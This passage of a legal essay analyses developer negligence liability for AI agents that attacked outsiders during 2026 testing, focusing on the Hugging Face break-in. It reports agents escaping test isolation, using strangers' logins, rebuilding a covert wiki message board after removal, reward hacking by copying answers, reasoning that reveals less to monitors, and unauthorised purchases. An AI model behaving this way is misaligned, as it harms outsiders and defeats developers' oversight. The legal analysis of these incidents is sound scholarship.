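Abungu proposes changing only the duty element of negligence. In states where courts decide duty from the facts of each case, he argues that they should treat any personal injury from an autonomous agent's misuse, misalignment or malfunction as foreseeable when deciding whether a duty exists. In states that presume a duty, he would allow policy exceptions only in extraordinary circumstances, such as a serious threat to national security. The jury would still decide whether the developer had been careless and whether the injury was too remote. Abungu expressly excludes purely economic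 losses, so his reform could help the family of a patient who died because an agent disabled a hospital's computers, but not a company that had to pay for an investigation after a break-in.

One objection is that developers don't choose opacity, because it is a property of the technology. Abungu replies that they chose the technology, and that its popularity across the industry doesn't make it reasonable, since courts sometimes find a whole industry's customs careless. But he accepts that the transparent alternatives are less capable. Nobody knows how to build a modern coding agent from decision trees, so developers must often choose between an opaque agent and no agent. If building an opaque agent is itself wrongful, the argument leads towards strict liability rather than negligence.

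The lawyer Dilan Esper and the law professor Gregory Keating argue that making people liable for unforeseeable injuries is unfair and won't make them more careful, because nobody can guard against what they can't anticipate. Abungu answers that breach and proximate cause would still require foreseeability, and that easier access to court is valuable in itself. He also thinks the change might encourage more transparent designs.

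His reform would make less difference in California, where judges already consider foreseeability by category. The victim of a test-time attack also does not need to prove that the developer chose opacity, because the developer plainly chose to run the agents and to rely on a particular barrier between them and everyone else.

### Financial loss

The main obstacle for most hacked companies is that their losses are purely economic. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), local businesses sued over income they lost when residents left the area after a leak at a gas storage site. The California Supreme Court accepted that the gas company had a duty to avoid injuring people and property, but not a duty to prevent purely economic losses. It defined these as financial losses that don't arise from physical injury to property, or from a physical, emotional or reputational injury for which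 a person could sue. California judges don't presume a duty to prevent such losses, so a hacked company can't rely on section 1714 alone and wait for the developer to justify an exception.

The main exception is for a special relationship, which has a narrower meaning here than in *Tarasoff*. The claimant must have been an intended beneficiary of a transaction that the defendant carried out carelessly. A woman who lost an inheritance because a notary prepared a will badly could recover, as could a restaurant owner whose landlord's contractor finished renovations late. Hugging Face would struggle to fit this exception because OpenAI, although a customer, did not run the hacking tests for Hugging Face's benefit.

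The California Supreme Court was worried about claims without a natural limit. A careless driver who blocks a bridge must pay for the car he hits, but he could be ruined if he also had to compensate every business whose customers were stuck in traffic. A hacked company can argue that it resembles the owner of the car, because the agents entered its own systems and the number of companies in that position is limited. This is a good reason to treat direct victims differently. But the court defined the rule by the type of loss, not by how directly the claimant suffered it, so a trial judge may feel bound to apply the rule to the company anyway.

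### Are damaged data or seized computers property damage?

Victims can avoid the economic loss rule by showing physical damage to their property. They can then usually also recover the financial losses that follow from that damage, so minor damage may support a much larger claim.

An attack that makes a machine overheat and break clearly causes property damage. Copying data is at the other extreme, because the owner still has the files and the computer works as before. Deleted or corrupted data is a harder case. Erasing a file changes the physical state of the disk, but the disk can still store new files. In *Ward General* (2003), a California appeal court held that an insurance policy covering direct physical loss did not cover the loss of a database. The court was interpreting a contract, so the decision doesn't settle what counts as damage in negligence, but it would help a developer argue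 that lost data isn't property damage.

If agents take over a computer, its owner may lose the use of it even though it isn't physically damaged. *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) offers some guidance. A former Intel employee had sent emails criticizing the company to thousands of its staff. The California Supreme Court held that he had not committed a trespass against Intel's computers, because the messages neither damaged them nor impaired their functioning. The court did not count the time staff spent reading and blocking the emails as an injury to the computers. *Hamidi* concerned intentional conduct, but a court might make a similar distinction in negligence between agents that merely read files and agents that slow or disable a computer.

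Hugging Face would have a weak claim if this were the test. Unless OpenAI's agents impaired its machines as well as copying from them, its likely losses are the costs of investigating, replacing credentials and reassuring customers, which are hard to describe as physical damage.

### A duty based on what a human wrongdoer would do

Ramakrishnan calls this gap a "remedial black hole". In one of his examples, which is close to the Hugging Face attack, a model repeatedly enters a company's database. It causes no tangible damage or loss of data, but the company has to spend heavily on understanding the threat and protecting itself. A person who did the same might violate the CFAA, the main federal hacking law. But under existing negligence law, the company could not recover its costs from a careless developer.

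He proposes that developers should have to take reasonable care not to create and release agents that commit acts that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a comparable human did them. Courts would use laws such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to decide which behaviour is covered, and the victim would still have to prove that the developer was careless. He opposes a general duty to prevent economic loss because he considers it far too broad.

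Ramakrishnan gives several reasons for going this far. Developers have promised governments that they will guard against such behaviour, and governments may have regulated them less as a result. Courts have created new claims before when the law fell behind ordinary ideas of right and wrong, as with invasions of privacy. They have also been more willing to protect people from economic loss when those people depend heavily on the defendant's care. A developer also has an especially close connection to an agent's misconduct because it made the agent.

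He finds some support in *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court allowed a claim against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded outsiders. The loss was purely economic, but the majority emphasised that the bank knew or should have known that the employee was likely to commit fraud. The comparison helps someone attacked by an AI system that had misbehaved in earlier tests. But the case concerned supervision of a human employee, and it does not bind California's courts.

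The proposal would also need refining to cover attacks during testing, because Ramakrishnan writes of agents that developers create and release, and an agent under test has not been released. Extending the proposed duty to agents under test would fit his reasoning, since he argues elsewhere that negligence should cover models that escape from tests. Comparing the agent with a human is a harder problem. Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems after concluding that they were simulated, and a person who honestly believed that might not have the intent that a hacking offence requires. Courts would have to decide whether to assume a guilty state of mind or look for evidence of one in the model's reasoning. Assuming one would help victims more, because a mistaken agent harms them just as much.

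### English law

English courts could also apply ordinary negligence law to AI. On 7 July 2026, four days before the break-in at Hugging Face, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published a legal statement on unintended harms caused by AI. The taskforce is a government-supported initiative chaired by Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of England's most senior judges, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). The statement does not bind courts, but a judge may find it persuasive.

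Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) regards negligence as the main route to liability where there is no contract, and sees no conceptual reason why it can't apply to AI. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) says that developers of AI for a narrow purpose will often owe duties, while developers of general-purpose models are less exposed. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* (2026) adds that general-purpose developers will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harms that occur once others are using their models.

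That distinction should not help a developer much after an attack during testing, because nobody downstream was using the model. Two of the taskforce's other conclusions would help the victim. Pinsent Masons reports that the taskforce considers developer liability more likely when a system is more autonomous. A&O Shearman's *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law* notes the other conclusion, that developers could be liable for creating a "source of danger". A hacking agent with a possible route to the internet fits that description well.

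English courts are also less strict than some American courts about whether the exact way an accident happened had to be foreseeable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a Scottish case that English courts follow, a boy suffered burns when a paraffin lamp fell into an open manhole and exploded. The House of Lords allowed his claim because burns were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not.

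Financial loss is a serious obstacle in England too. Bristows' *Can AI be sued* summarises the taskforce's draft as treating the negligence analysis as essentially the same for physical and economic loss, but the results often differ. In *Spartan Steel* (1973), contractors carelessly cut the power to a factory. The owner recovered the value of the metal spoiled in its furnace and the lost profit on it, but not the profit on later batches it could not start. A hacked company that had lost only money would usually need to show that the developer had assumed responsibility towards it, which is difficult for a stranger. It might do better under data protection law or another branch of law that the taskforce left out of its statement, according to Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026).

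## What counts as notice of the risk?

A developer that owes a duty of care must take the precautions that a reasonable developer would take with the same information. The victim therefore has to prove what information the developer had, or should have had, before the attack. California's *Civil Code § 18* recognises two kinds of notice. Actual notice is "express information of a fact", while the law attributes constructive notice to people whether or not they had the information. Negligence lawyers usually add a category in between, called reason to know. AI testing in 2026 produced an example of each:

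- Actual knowledge: somebody was aware of the fact. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders knew that agents were using a software library as a route to other parts of the company's network, because they had traced the activity themselves.
- Reason to know: somebody had information from which a reasonable person would infer the fact without investigating further. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents on the internet without permission. A reasonable observer would infer that other agents in the same environment could get out too.
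- Constructive knowledge: nobody was aware of the fact, but a reasonable developer would have found it out. Anthropic had held transcripts of Claude attacking a real organisation for about three months before it reviewed them in July. A jury could decide that a reasonable developer would have looked sooner.

Constructive knowledge is enough for negligence, though generally not for recklessness or punitive damages. Whether actual or constructive, the knowledge must be of the danger to outsiders. The responders of 27 June may not have known that any agents had reached the internet, so a court would have to ask what they knew about that danger, not simply whether the company "had notice".

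### Sources of notice, from vague to specific

A warning helps a victim's case more if it closely matches what later happened. The table ranks six possible sources of warning, starting with the least specific. A system card is a developer's report of a model's test results and known faults. A near miss is an escape or attempted attack that harms no outsider.

| Source | What it can prove | What it leaves out |
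|---|---|---|
| General warnings about AI | People in the industry expected attacks of this kind | Which models and tests are dangerous |
| A high score on a hacking test | This model can break into computers | Whether it would do so without an instruction |
| Another developer's disclosed incident | Agents under test can harm real outsiders | Whether this developer's models and barriers have the same faults |
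| Misbehaviour recorded in a system card | This model has broken rules | Whether it would do so in other conditions, or harm outsiders |
| A near miss in the developer's own tests | This model got past this barrier, or tried to | Whether a repair has worked |
| A complaint from a victim | The harm is real and may be continuing | Often, whose agents are responsible |

General warnings are most useful for showing that a category of harm was foreseeable. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI has warned for nearly a decade of AI-powered cyberattacks. An engineer could not have learned from such warnings which test to stop. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. That allegation may be more useful to a victim, because a company that promises a precaution has evidently recognised the need for it.

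An incident at one developer can quickly change what a reasonable company would do at another, even though their models are different. Anthropic started its review two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. A developer that kept running similar tests after July without checking its own barriers would find it hard to argue that it didn't know about the danger.

A system card can also give notice that a safeguard has weakened. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that, in OpenAI's tests, the written reasoning of its Astra model revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour than that of its predecessor. Such a finding gives the developer reason not to depend on reading the model's reasoning to catch an attack, though it does not show that the model will attack anyone.

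Near misses are more specific, but people can interpret them differently. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned from an outage in early July that agents had taken over its software library. The company cleared the agents' message board, closed the flaw and believed it had solved the problem, but on 8 July agents rebuilt the board another way. OpenAI had treated the near miss as a software fault, while a victim would call it evidence of how the agents behave.

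A complaint is the most specific warning, but it usually comes too late for the first victim and may never reach the right company. OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to the German wiki they used as a message board, and the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, but Nolan does not report that the moderators complained to the company.

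The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, found that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors connected with OpenAI viewed the site. It inferred that employees had discovered the agents and shut them down. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. A victim who wanted to use any of this as notice of the Hugging Face attack would have to show that employees found out before 11 July.

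### Ability and tendency

A hacking test measures what an agent can do when told to attack, not how often it would attack without being told. A successful test therefore gives the developer no reason to expect unprompted attacks unless the agent has also been probing other people's systems without being told to.

To show that the developer had notice of the risk, a victim of an uninstructed attack needs evidence of the model's tendencies as well as its abilities. Evidence of ability comes closer to showing notice when the attack happens during a hacking exercise in testing, because the developer has already told the agent to attack something. It is still uncertain whether the agent will keep to its assigned target.

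OpenAI's records contained evidence of this tendency two months before the attack. On 13 May, according to OpenAI, an agent that could not find a file it needed searched Hugging Face using somebody else's login, though nobody had told it to. OpenAI's investigation also found that training may have encouraged such behaviour. In one training run, Axios reported, agents increasingly learned to exploit their surroundings when their proper tools failed, and some earned rewards for it. One broke into a program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and received credit for success. But OpenAI says it found this afterwards, so it is evidence of what the company could have learned rather than what its staff knew.

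The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI was "well aware" that its models behave unpredictably and often take destructive or deceptive actions to complete a task. If the state can prove this, it will have evidence that OpenAI knew its models tended to act this way, as well as that they were able to.

OpenAI describes the attack as an "outlier scenario" that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent agents and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. This is a reasonable defence if the combination was hard to predict. However, all three elements were in the company's records by mid-May, from the failed escape of 8 May and the notes that agents began leaving days later. It is harder to establish whether anyone at OpenAI knew enough of this to see the danger.

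### Whose knowledge is the company's?

A nonprofit that sued OpenAI argues that the company knew hundreds of agents were "running amok", according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. A company knows things only through people, so a court has to decide whose knowledge counts as the company's.

The law usually treats an employee's knowledge as the employer's, a rule called imputation. Under California's *Civil Code § 2332*, an employer has notice of whatever its legal agents, including employees, know and should pass on if acting in good faith and with ordinary care. What the responders learned on 27 June could therefore count as OpenAI's knowledge even if they never told their managers.

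A stranger may not be able to use this rule. In *Lucas v. Pollock* (1992), the California Court of Appeal quoted an earlier decision that limited imputed knowledge to cases where the third person was dealing with the legal agent. The reason was that people who do business through a representative should be able to rely on what the representative knows. Hugging Face was not dealing with the staff who ran OpenAI's tests.

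In an ordinary negligence claim, the simplest way for the victim to avoid this problem is to rely on the employees' carelessness instead of their knowledge. California's *Civil Code § 2338* makes an employer responsible to third persons for its legal agents' negligence in the course of its business. If the on-call staff were careless in letting the run continue, or the team that saw agents on the internet was careless in not raising the alarm, OpenAI would be liable for that carelessness.

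A company is harder to hold liable for negligence if no single employee knew enough to be careless. *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, an article on corporate crime, describes how managers could exploit this loophole by dividing up the work so that nobody understood all of it. The "collective knowledge" theory closes the loophole by adding together what different employees knew.

The leading case is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Banks had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions a customer presented several cheques together, each for less than $10,000, and received more than $10,000 in cash in total. The bank reported none of these withdrawals at the time. The trial judge told jurors that if one employee knew part of the reporting requirement, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew all of it.

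The bank objected that this would convict it merely for poor internal communication. The appeal court upheld the conviction, reasoning that large companies divide knowledge among their staff and can't claim innocence just because no single employee had all of it. But the crime also required wilfulness, which pooled knowledge was not enough to prove. Jurors had to find that an employee had acted wilfully or that the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference". There was evidence of both. A former teller testified that a head teller had deliberately not filed a report because the man was "a good customer", and employees who suspected him of evading the rules had not asked whether his withdrawals were reportable.

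Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026), in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics*, argue that the conviction depended on the head teller's intent. They work for a law firm that defends companies and give little weight to the evidence of organisational indifference. Still, later practice supports their view that the theory has a limited role in criminal cases. When prosecutors charged the utility Pacific Gas and Electric, they told a grand jury in California that it could consider the actions of all the company's employees. The court let the charges stand, but at trial it told jurors they could find that the company had acted wilfully only if a particular employee had. In December 2025, senior Justice Department officials said prosecutors should generally pursue a company only if they could also charge an individual.

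The D.C. Circuit (2010) rejected the theory in a civil case against SAIC, a contractor accused of hiding conflicts of interest from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The trial judge had told jurors to combine all the employees' knowledge into "one collective pool of information". The appeal court held that this instruction was wrong under the False Claims Act, which penalises people who knowingly cheat the government. The instruction could turn a communication failure into fraud, even at a company that had taken reasonable steps to find conflicts. The court added that a company whose structure kept it from learning the truth might still have acted with deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard.

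These criticisms have much less force in a negligence claim. The bank complained that the theory punished it for communicating badly, but communicating badly can itself be negligent. Suppose one OpenAI team knew that agents had reached the internet, another knew that they were cooperating, and the researchers knew that many of the agents' tasks were impossible. A victim can argue that a reasonable developer would have had a system for bringing these facts together, without having to prove that the company collectively "knew" all three. The theory matters more for punitive damages and criminal charges, where a failure to connect warnings is usually not enough.

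In *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, Diamantis criticises the law for applying the same doctrine to every company, although the significance of knowledge varies with a company's size and industry. His point could help victims of AI attacks, because a developer whose products can search and summarise huge numbers of records should find it easier to connect warnings than a bank did in the 1980s.

### Is an unread alert or log notice?

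An unopened monitoring alert or an unread log of an attack does not give anyone actual knowledge. It may still give constructive notice, depending partly on what else the staff knew.

Under California's *Civil Code § 19*, people who know of circumstances that would make a prudent person inquire have constructive notice of what they might have learned by inquiring. An unread log does not meet this test by itself, because someone must first have learned of something suspicious. After that, the log's contents can count against the developer. OpenAI's team saw agents on the internet in late May. A prudent developer might then have searched its records for similar cases, and might have found that agents had used strangers' Hugging Face accounts, which would have warned it of a danger to outsiders.

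Negligence law can go further, because jurors may ask whether a reasonable developer would have read the log without that prompt. In *Ortega v. Kmart* (2001), a shopper slipped on spilled milk and could not prove how long it had been there. The California Supreme Court held that if the shop had not inspected the floor within a reasonable time, jurors could infer that the spill had been there long enough for staff to find it. A developer that never reads its transcripts is in a similar position to a shop that fails to inspect its floor.

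Transcripts take longer to inspect than a shop floor, but developers can use AI to help. Anthropic needed less than a day to find signs of trouble among 141,006 runs. OpenAI has since reviewed millions of past runs, though it says hindsight made it better at spotting the behaviour, and a jury should take that into account.

An unread alert is generally worse for the developer than an unread log, because the developer set up the alert to get somebody's attention. The developer's best excuse would be that there were so many false alarms that staff had to choose which alerts to investigate, but it would then need to show that it had a sensible way of choosing. A developer that avoids reading an alert because it fears what it will learn risks being found wilfully blind, which is more serious than being careless.

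### The dangerous-animal rule

In negligence, notice affects which precautions are reasonable, but the victim still has to prove carelessness. Notice can remove that requirement when an animal causes the harm. Under section 23 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, reproduced in Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability*, owners who know or have reason to know that an animal has dangerous tendencies abnormal for its category are strictly liable for physical harm that results from those tendencies. If a dog has already attacked visitors without provocation, its owner can be liable for the next attack even if the owner kept it behind a good fence.

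The comparison with AI has some appeal because a developer keeps something that can act without direction, benefits from keeping it, controls the barrier around it and may learn from tests that it attacks without being asked. If a similar rule had applied to OpenAI in July, liability would have depended on whether the company knew, or had reason to know, of the tendency that caused the harm, not on whether its repairs were reasonable.

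It is hard to decide what is abnormal for an AI model. In the Washington Court of Appeals' *Rhodes v. MacHugh*, a man injured by a ram argued that its owner should be strictly liable because rams are more dangerous than other sheep. The court refused, according to LexPlug's *Jay H. Rhodes v. Rodney MacHugh*, because the law required knowledge that the particular animal was abnormally dangerous. The judges noted that rams are useful for breeding, and thought negligence law dealt adequately with the extra risk because it requires care in proportion to the animal's character.

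If most advanced AI models would attack outsiders under the same test conditions, the tendency is normal for the category, as it is for rams, and section 23 would not apply. A developer's legal position would then improve as its competitors' models behaved worse. Section 22 avoids this problem for wild animals by imposing strict liability even if the owner did not know the individual animal was dangerous, but it covers only kinds of animal that are likely to cause personal injury if unrestrained.

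A model also doesn't remain one individual the way an animal does. A developer can run thousands of copies of it, retrain it and replace it within months. One dog's bite reveals little about another dog, but training can pass a habit on to a new model. Research agents rebuilt the message board in July, and OpenAI says it trained them while agents were using the first board. A court would have to decide whether notice about one version counts as notice about the next.

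Section 23 would in any case do little for a victim with only financial losses. There is also no obvious principle for extending it to machines. *The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability* (Simons, 2009) quotes the Restatement's acknowledgement that strict liability consists of several specific doctrines, not a single rule.

The doctrine for abnormally dangerous activities concerns the defendant's conduct instead of an individual animal's character, so it may seem more suitable. But it requires a highly significant risk of physical harm that remains even when everyone takes reasonable care. Lewis & Clark Law School gives the example of a farmer whose controlled fires escape about 10 percent of the time despite all reasonable precautions. OpenAI says monitoring would have alerted it more than a day before the breach, which suggests that reasonable care might have prevented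 the attack.

English law similarly distinguishes between kinds of animal and individual animals. The Animals Act 1971 imposes strict liability for dangerous species, as an Oxford University Press textbook chapter explains. For other animals, the keeper must generally have known of the dangerous characteristic, but the knowledge of an employee in charge of the animal also counts.

### Does liability for knowledge discourage testing?

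Under the dangerous-animal rule, owners are strictly liable only for tendencies they know or have reason to know about, which gives them a reason not to study their animals too closely. Ramakrishnan objects that liability law gives AI developers a similar incentive.

If a developer's agents disable hospital computers after it has run thousands of tests, recorded a dozen escapes and circulated the results, its files prove that it knew of the risk. A developer that ran no tests before its agents did the same damage would have no such files to hand over. Fear of creating this evidence could also lead developers to write less down, tell fewer colleagues and disclose fewer incidents. They already face little legal pressure to disclose. Nolan reports that no US legislation required OpenAI to reveal the wiki episode.

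Knowing about a danger isn't negligent in itself. The first developer can answer a negligence claim by showing that it investigated the escapes, strengthened its barriers and paused the tests until it understood the cause. It would be negligent only if it did too little in response to what it learned. Those precautions would be no defence under a rule like section 23, which is a strong reason not to extend the dangerous-animal rule to AI.

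Under the doctrine of constructive knowledge, the law can treat a developer that did not test its agents as knowing what tests would have revealed, if a reasonable company would have run them. But the victim has to prove what the tests would have revealed without any results from the developer. Competitors' published tests may provide some of that evidence. Even then, a developer that did not test would usually be less likely to face punitive damages than one that did.

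If developers must investigate after a warning, they can't stop looking at the first bad sign, but they can still try to avoid seeing one. That is now harder with hacking tests, because the disclosures of 2026 gave every developer that runs them an outside warning. The duty to investigate helps less with dangers that nobody has yet discovered. The duty also has limits, and the D.C. Circuit noted that Congress wanted government contractors to have only a "limited duty to inquire", not a burdensome one.

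Compulsory reporting would give developers less reason to stay silent about incidents. According to Nolan, the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most severe within two. Such a rule does more to prevent concealment than ignorance, because a developer can't report an incident it hasn't noticed.

Safe harbours, which protect a company from liability if it meets certain conditions, do the most to remove developers' incentive not to look for dangerous behaviour in their systems. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes a version that would give developers immunity in exchange for measures such as outside audits and disclosure. They could then investigate without creating evidence for a future claimant.

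Victims, however, would lose their claims against audited developers. Haykel also discusses no-fault compensation schemes, which could cover these victims. He points out that agents can cause harm even when a developer has taken precautions. For example, OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs without permission, although the company had designed safeguards to prevent unauthorised purchases.

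The value of a safe harbour also depends on the quality of the audit. Nolan reports that OpenAI set the terms of the outside review of the Hugging Face attack and gave the investigators only a few days on site. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told her that groups doing such reviews depend on developers for continued access and want to stay on good terms with them. If a review on those terms were enough for immunity, developers could obtain immunity too easily.

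A narrower safe harbour could protect audited developers from punitive damages but not from compensation claims, and exclude developers that ignored the auditors' findings. Injured third parties would then not have to give up compensation to encourage testing. Developers would still have some reason to avoid testing, because the results could help a victim prove negligence.

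## Which safeguards does reasonable care require?

A developer with notice of a risk must take the precautions a reasonable developer would take, but not every possible precaution. The best-known test for which precautions are reasonable comes from the American judge Learned Hand's decision in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a case about a sunken barge.

### Weighing cost against risk

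In January 1944, two men from a tug adjusted the ropes that held a row of barges to a Manhattan pier. The row broke loose, and one barge, the *Anna C*, drifted onto a tanker's propeller, which made a hole in the barge's hull. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak because its attendant had left the previous evening. The barge sank with its cargo of flour. The court had to decide whether the attendant's absence was a fault that should reduce the owner's compensation.

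Hand reasoned that the care a barge owner must take depends on the probability that the barge will break loose (P), the loss if it does (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if B is less than P multiplied by L. The published opinion misprints the inequality as "B > PL", but Hand's words make the meaning clear.

Suppose a developer would have to spend $2 million to pause its hacking tests and rebuild the test environment, and a break-in would probably cost outsiders $50 million. The pause becomes worth its cost when the chance of a break-in reaches 4 percent. If no agent has ever escaped and the chance is 0.1 percent, the expected loss is $50,000, and skipping the pause is reasonable. If an agent then escapes and the developer learns from this that the chance is 10 percent, the expected loss is $5 million, and skipping the pause is negligent.

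This calculation assumes that the pause would remove the danger completely. If it only cut the chance of harm from 10 percent to 7 percent, it would save an expected $1.5 million, which is less than it costs. The two sides in a lawsuit would therefore argue about both the cost of a precaution and how well it would have worked.

They would also argue about the probability, which nobody can measure for a new kind of accident. If honest experts put it anywhere between 1 and 10 percent, the expected loss is between $500,000 and $5 million, and the formula gives no clear answer, though it still helps to organise the argument. Hand himself put no figures on his three variables. Under California's standard instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, jurors decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted, without having to calculate the expected loss.

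A single figure for the likely loss can also hide a small chance of disaster. If the same escape carries a 0.1 percent chance of disabling hospitals and causing $20 billion of harm, that adds $20 million to the expected loss, four times as much as the more likely break-in does. Most of the expected loss then comes from the disaster, whose probability is the hardest figure to estimate.

Finally, the formula treats a dollar saved by the developer as equal to a dollar lost by a stranger. Gabriel Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, points out that outsiders harmed by an AI system, unlike customers, can't put pressure on the developer by taking their business elsewhere. Without liability, a developer has little financial reason to consider outsiders' losses.

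### Applying the test to the disputed safeguards

*Carroll Towing* offers a close parallel to live monitoring. An attendant could have called for help before the *Anna C* sank, though he could not have stopped the barges from breaking loose. Monitoring can similarly limit the damage after an agent gets out. Hand required an attendant during daylight working hours, when crews were constantly moving barges in a crowded harbour, but not at all hours, since the barge "must not be the bargee's prison". A developer might likewise need staff to watch a large hacking test throughout, but not every routine coding run.

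Developers lose little by cutting network access when agents are supposed to attack a fictional target. They lose much more when the task is to research something on the web, so a reasonable developer might instead restrict the sites agents can reach. Developers also need to check that the isolation works. Anthropic and its testing firm both believed that their machines were offline, and testing the connection would have taken so little effort that even a small risk justified it.

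The burden is heaviest for refusal training and filters, which make a model turn down dangerous requests. Leaving them on can defeat the purpose of a test that measures the most a model can do, which is why OpenAI and Anthropic ran some of their tests with filters off. A jury could accept that reason and still ask how many agents had to run that way, and for how long. Turning off filters also raises the probability of harm, which gives the developer more reason to check that the test is isolated and to monitor the run.

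The $2 million decision in the example above is whether to stop testing after an escape. In July 2026, OpenAI resumed its hacking tests two days after shutting down the compromised library, once it had closed the route the agents had used. A court would compare the cost of a longer pause with the risk that remained after that repair.

Warning likely victims reduces the size of the loss more than its probability, because a company that knows agents have been using its accounts can replace its credentials and look for intruders. A warning costs little, but the developer must know whom to warn, so it can seldom give one before the first sign of trouble. The developer may fear bad publicity or a lawsuit, but a court would probably not count the discomfort of being found out as part of the burden.

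Limiting a model's release can reduce directed misuse and uninstructed attacks, but it does not protect people the model attacks during testing. Ramakrishnan describes how Anthropic gave one powerful model to selected organisations, including some responsible for critical infrastructure, before releasing it more widely. This approach gives defenders time to find and repair weaknesses. Much of the burden falls on the public, who must wait for a tool that could protect them too. Limiting release helps less once competitors release equally capable models.

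### The limits of industry custom

A developer may defend its testing by saying that its competitors test their models in the same way. Hand (1932) considered this kind of defence in *The T.J. Hooper*. In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges from Virginia to New York passed a sheltered anchorage in fair weather, and a gale then sank two of the barges. The tugs had no working radios, so their masters missed a forecast of stronger winds. Four other tows had taken shelter, partly because of an earlier, milder forecast.

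According to the part of the opinion reprinted in Whitney's *Economics 319*, a college course page, only one towing line supplied its tugs with radios, although a suitable set was cheap and fairly reliable. Hand still held the tugs' owner responsible. He accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but wrote that a whole trade may have "unduly lagged" and that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

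Custom remains useful evidence. In *Carroll Towing*, Hand left open whether harbour custom should decide if an attendant had to stay aboard at night. OpenAI and Anthropic both switched off filters, which suggests that people who test models see a real need to do so. But a practice that a handful of companies adopted within a few years deserves less weight than one that has survived long experience.

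A competitor's caution can also count against a developer, just as in The T.J. Hooper the four tows that took shelter counted against the tugs that sailed on. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found signs of trouble, whereas OpenAI let a run continue on 27 June after tracing an alert to it. OpenAI could fairly reply that Anthropic already knew about the attack on Hugging Face, while its own staff had no such example in June.

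Some scholars would judge AI developers as members of a profession. Ramakrishnan cites proposals by Chinmayi Sharma and Bryan Choi modelled on medical malpractice, where courts usually give much more weight to accepted practice. But following accepted practice does not always protect a doctor from liability. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), Washington's highest court found eye doctors negligent for not giving a patient under 40 a pressure test for glaucoma, although the profession did not routinely test people of that age.

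### Safety frameworks and statutes

Many developers publish a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangers they test for and how they will respond. If a developer ignores its own framework, a victim can argue that the company thought the missing step necessary and affordable. This is evidence of negligence but not proof, because a company may promise more than reasonable care requires. If courts treated every broken promise as negligence, developers would promise less. Following the framework is a weak defence, because the developer wrote it and may have promised less than reasonable care requires.

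California's SB 53 gives these documents legal force, because a large developer can face a civil penalty for not following the framework it must publish. The legislature also declared that safety will depend partly on "frontier developers taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks, a finding that Ramakrishnan quotes. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will also require safety protocols that address dangers including a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal. Illinois's SB 315 will add annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

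Breaking a safety law can establish negligence under a doctrine called negligence per se. In California, section 669 of the Evidence Code makes a court presume carelessness if four conditions hold:

- The defendant violated a statute or regulation.
- The violation caused death or injury to a person or property.
- The harm came from the kind of event that the law was meant to prevent.
- The victim belonged to the group that the law was meant to protect.

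The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a sensible person trying to obey the law would have done.

A victim of an attack like the one on Hugging Face would struggle to meet these conditions. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A break-in at one company usually causes far less harm, and a company that lost only money may not have suffered an injury to property. The victim might also fail to prove causation, since publishing a framework late does not cause an agent to escape. The presumption would be much more useful after a disaster, if the developer had skipped a safeguard that its framework required. In smaller cases, a violation could still be ordinary evidence of carelessness.

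Under section 16 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, complying with a statute is evidence of care, but a jury can still find negligence. Because SB 53 leaves developers to choose most of their own precautions, a company could publish a weak framework, follow it exactly and still be negligent.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so breaking its commitments would not be negligence per se. Reuters reported that six developers and technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The victim of a later attack could use that agreement to show that the companies thought such measures practical. It is weak evidence of what was reasonable in July, before they signed it.

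### When nobody can say what went wrong

All these arguments require the victim to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken, but an outsider may know only that an agent attacked. The doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself") sometimes lets jurors infer carelessness from the accident alone. In the English case *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a passer-by. He could not say how it had happened, but the court allowed his claim because barrels do not normally fall out of warehouses unless somebody has been careless.

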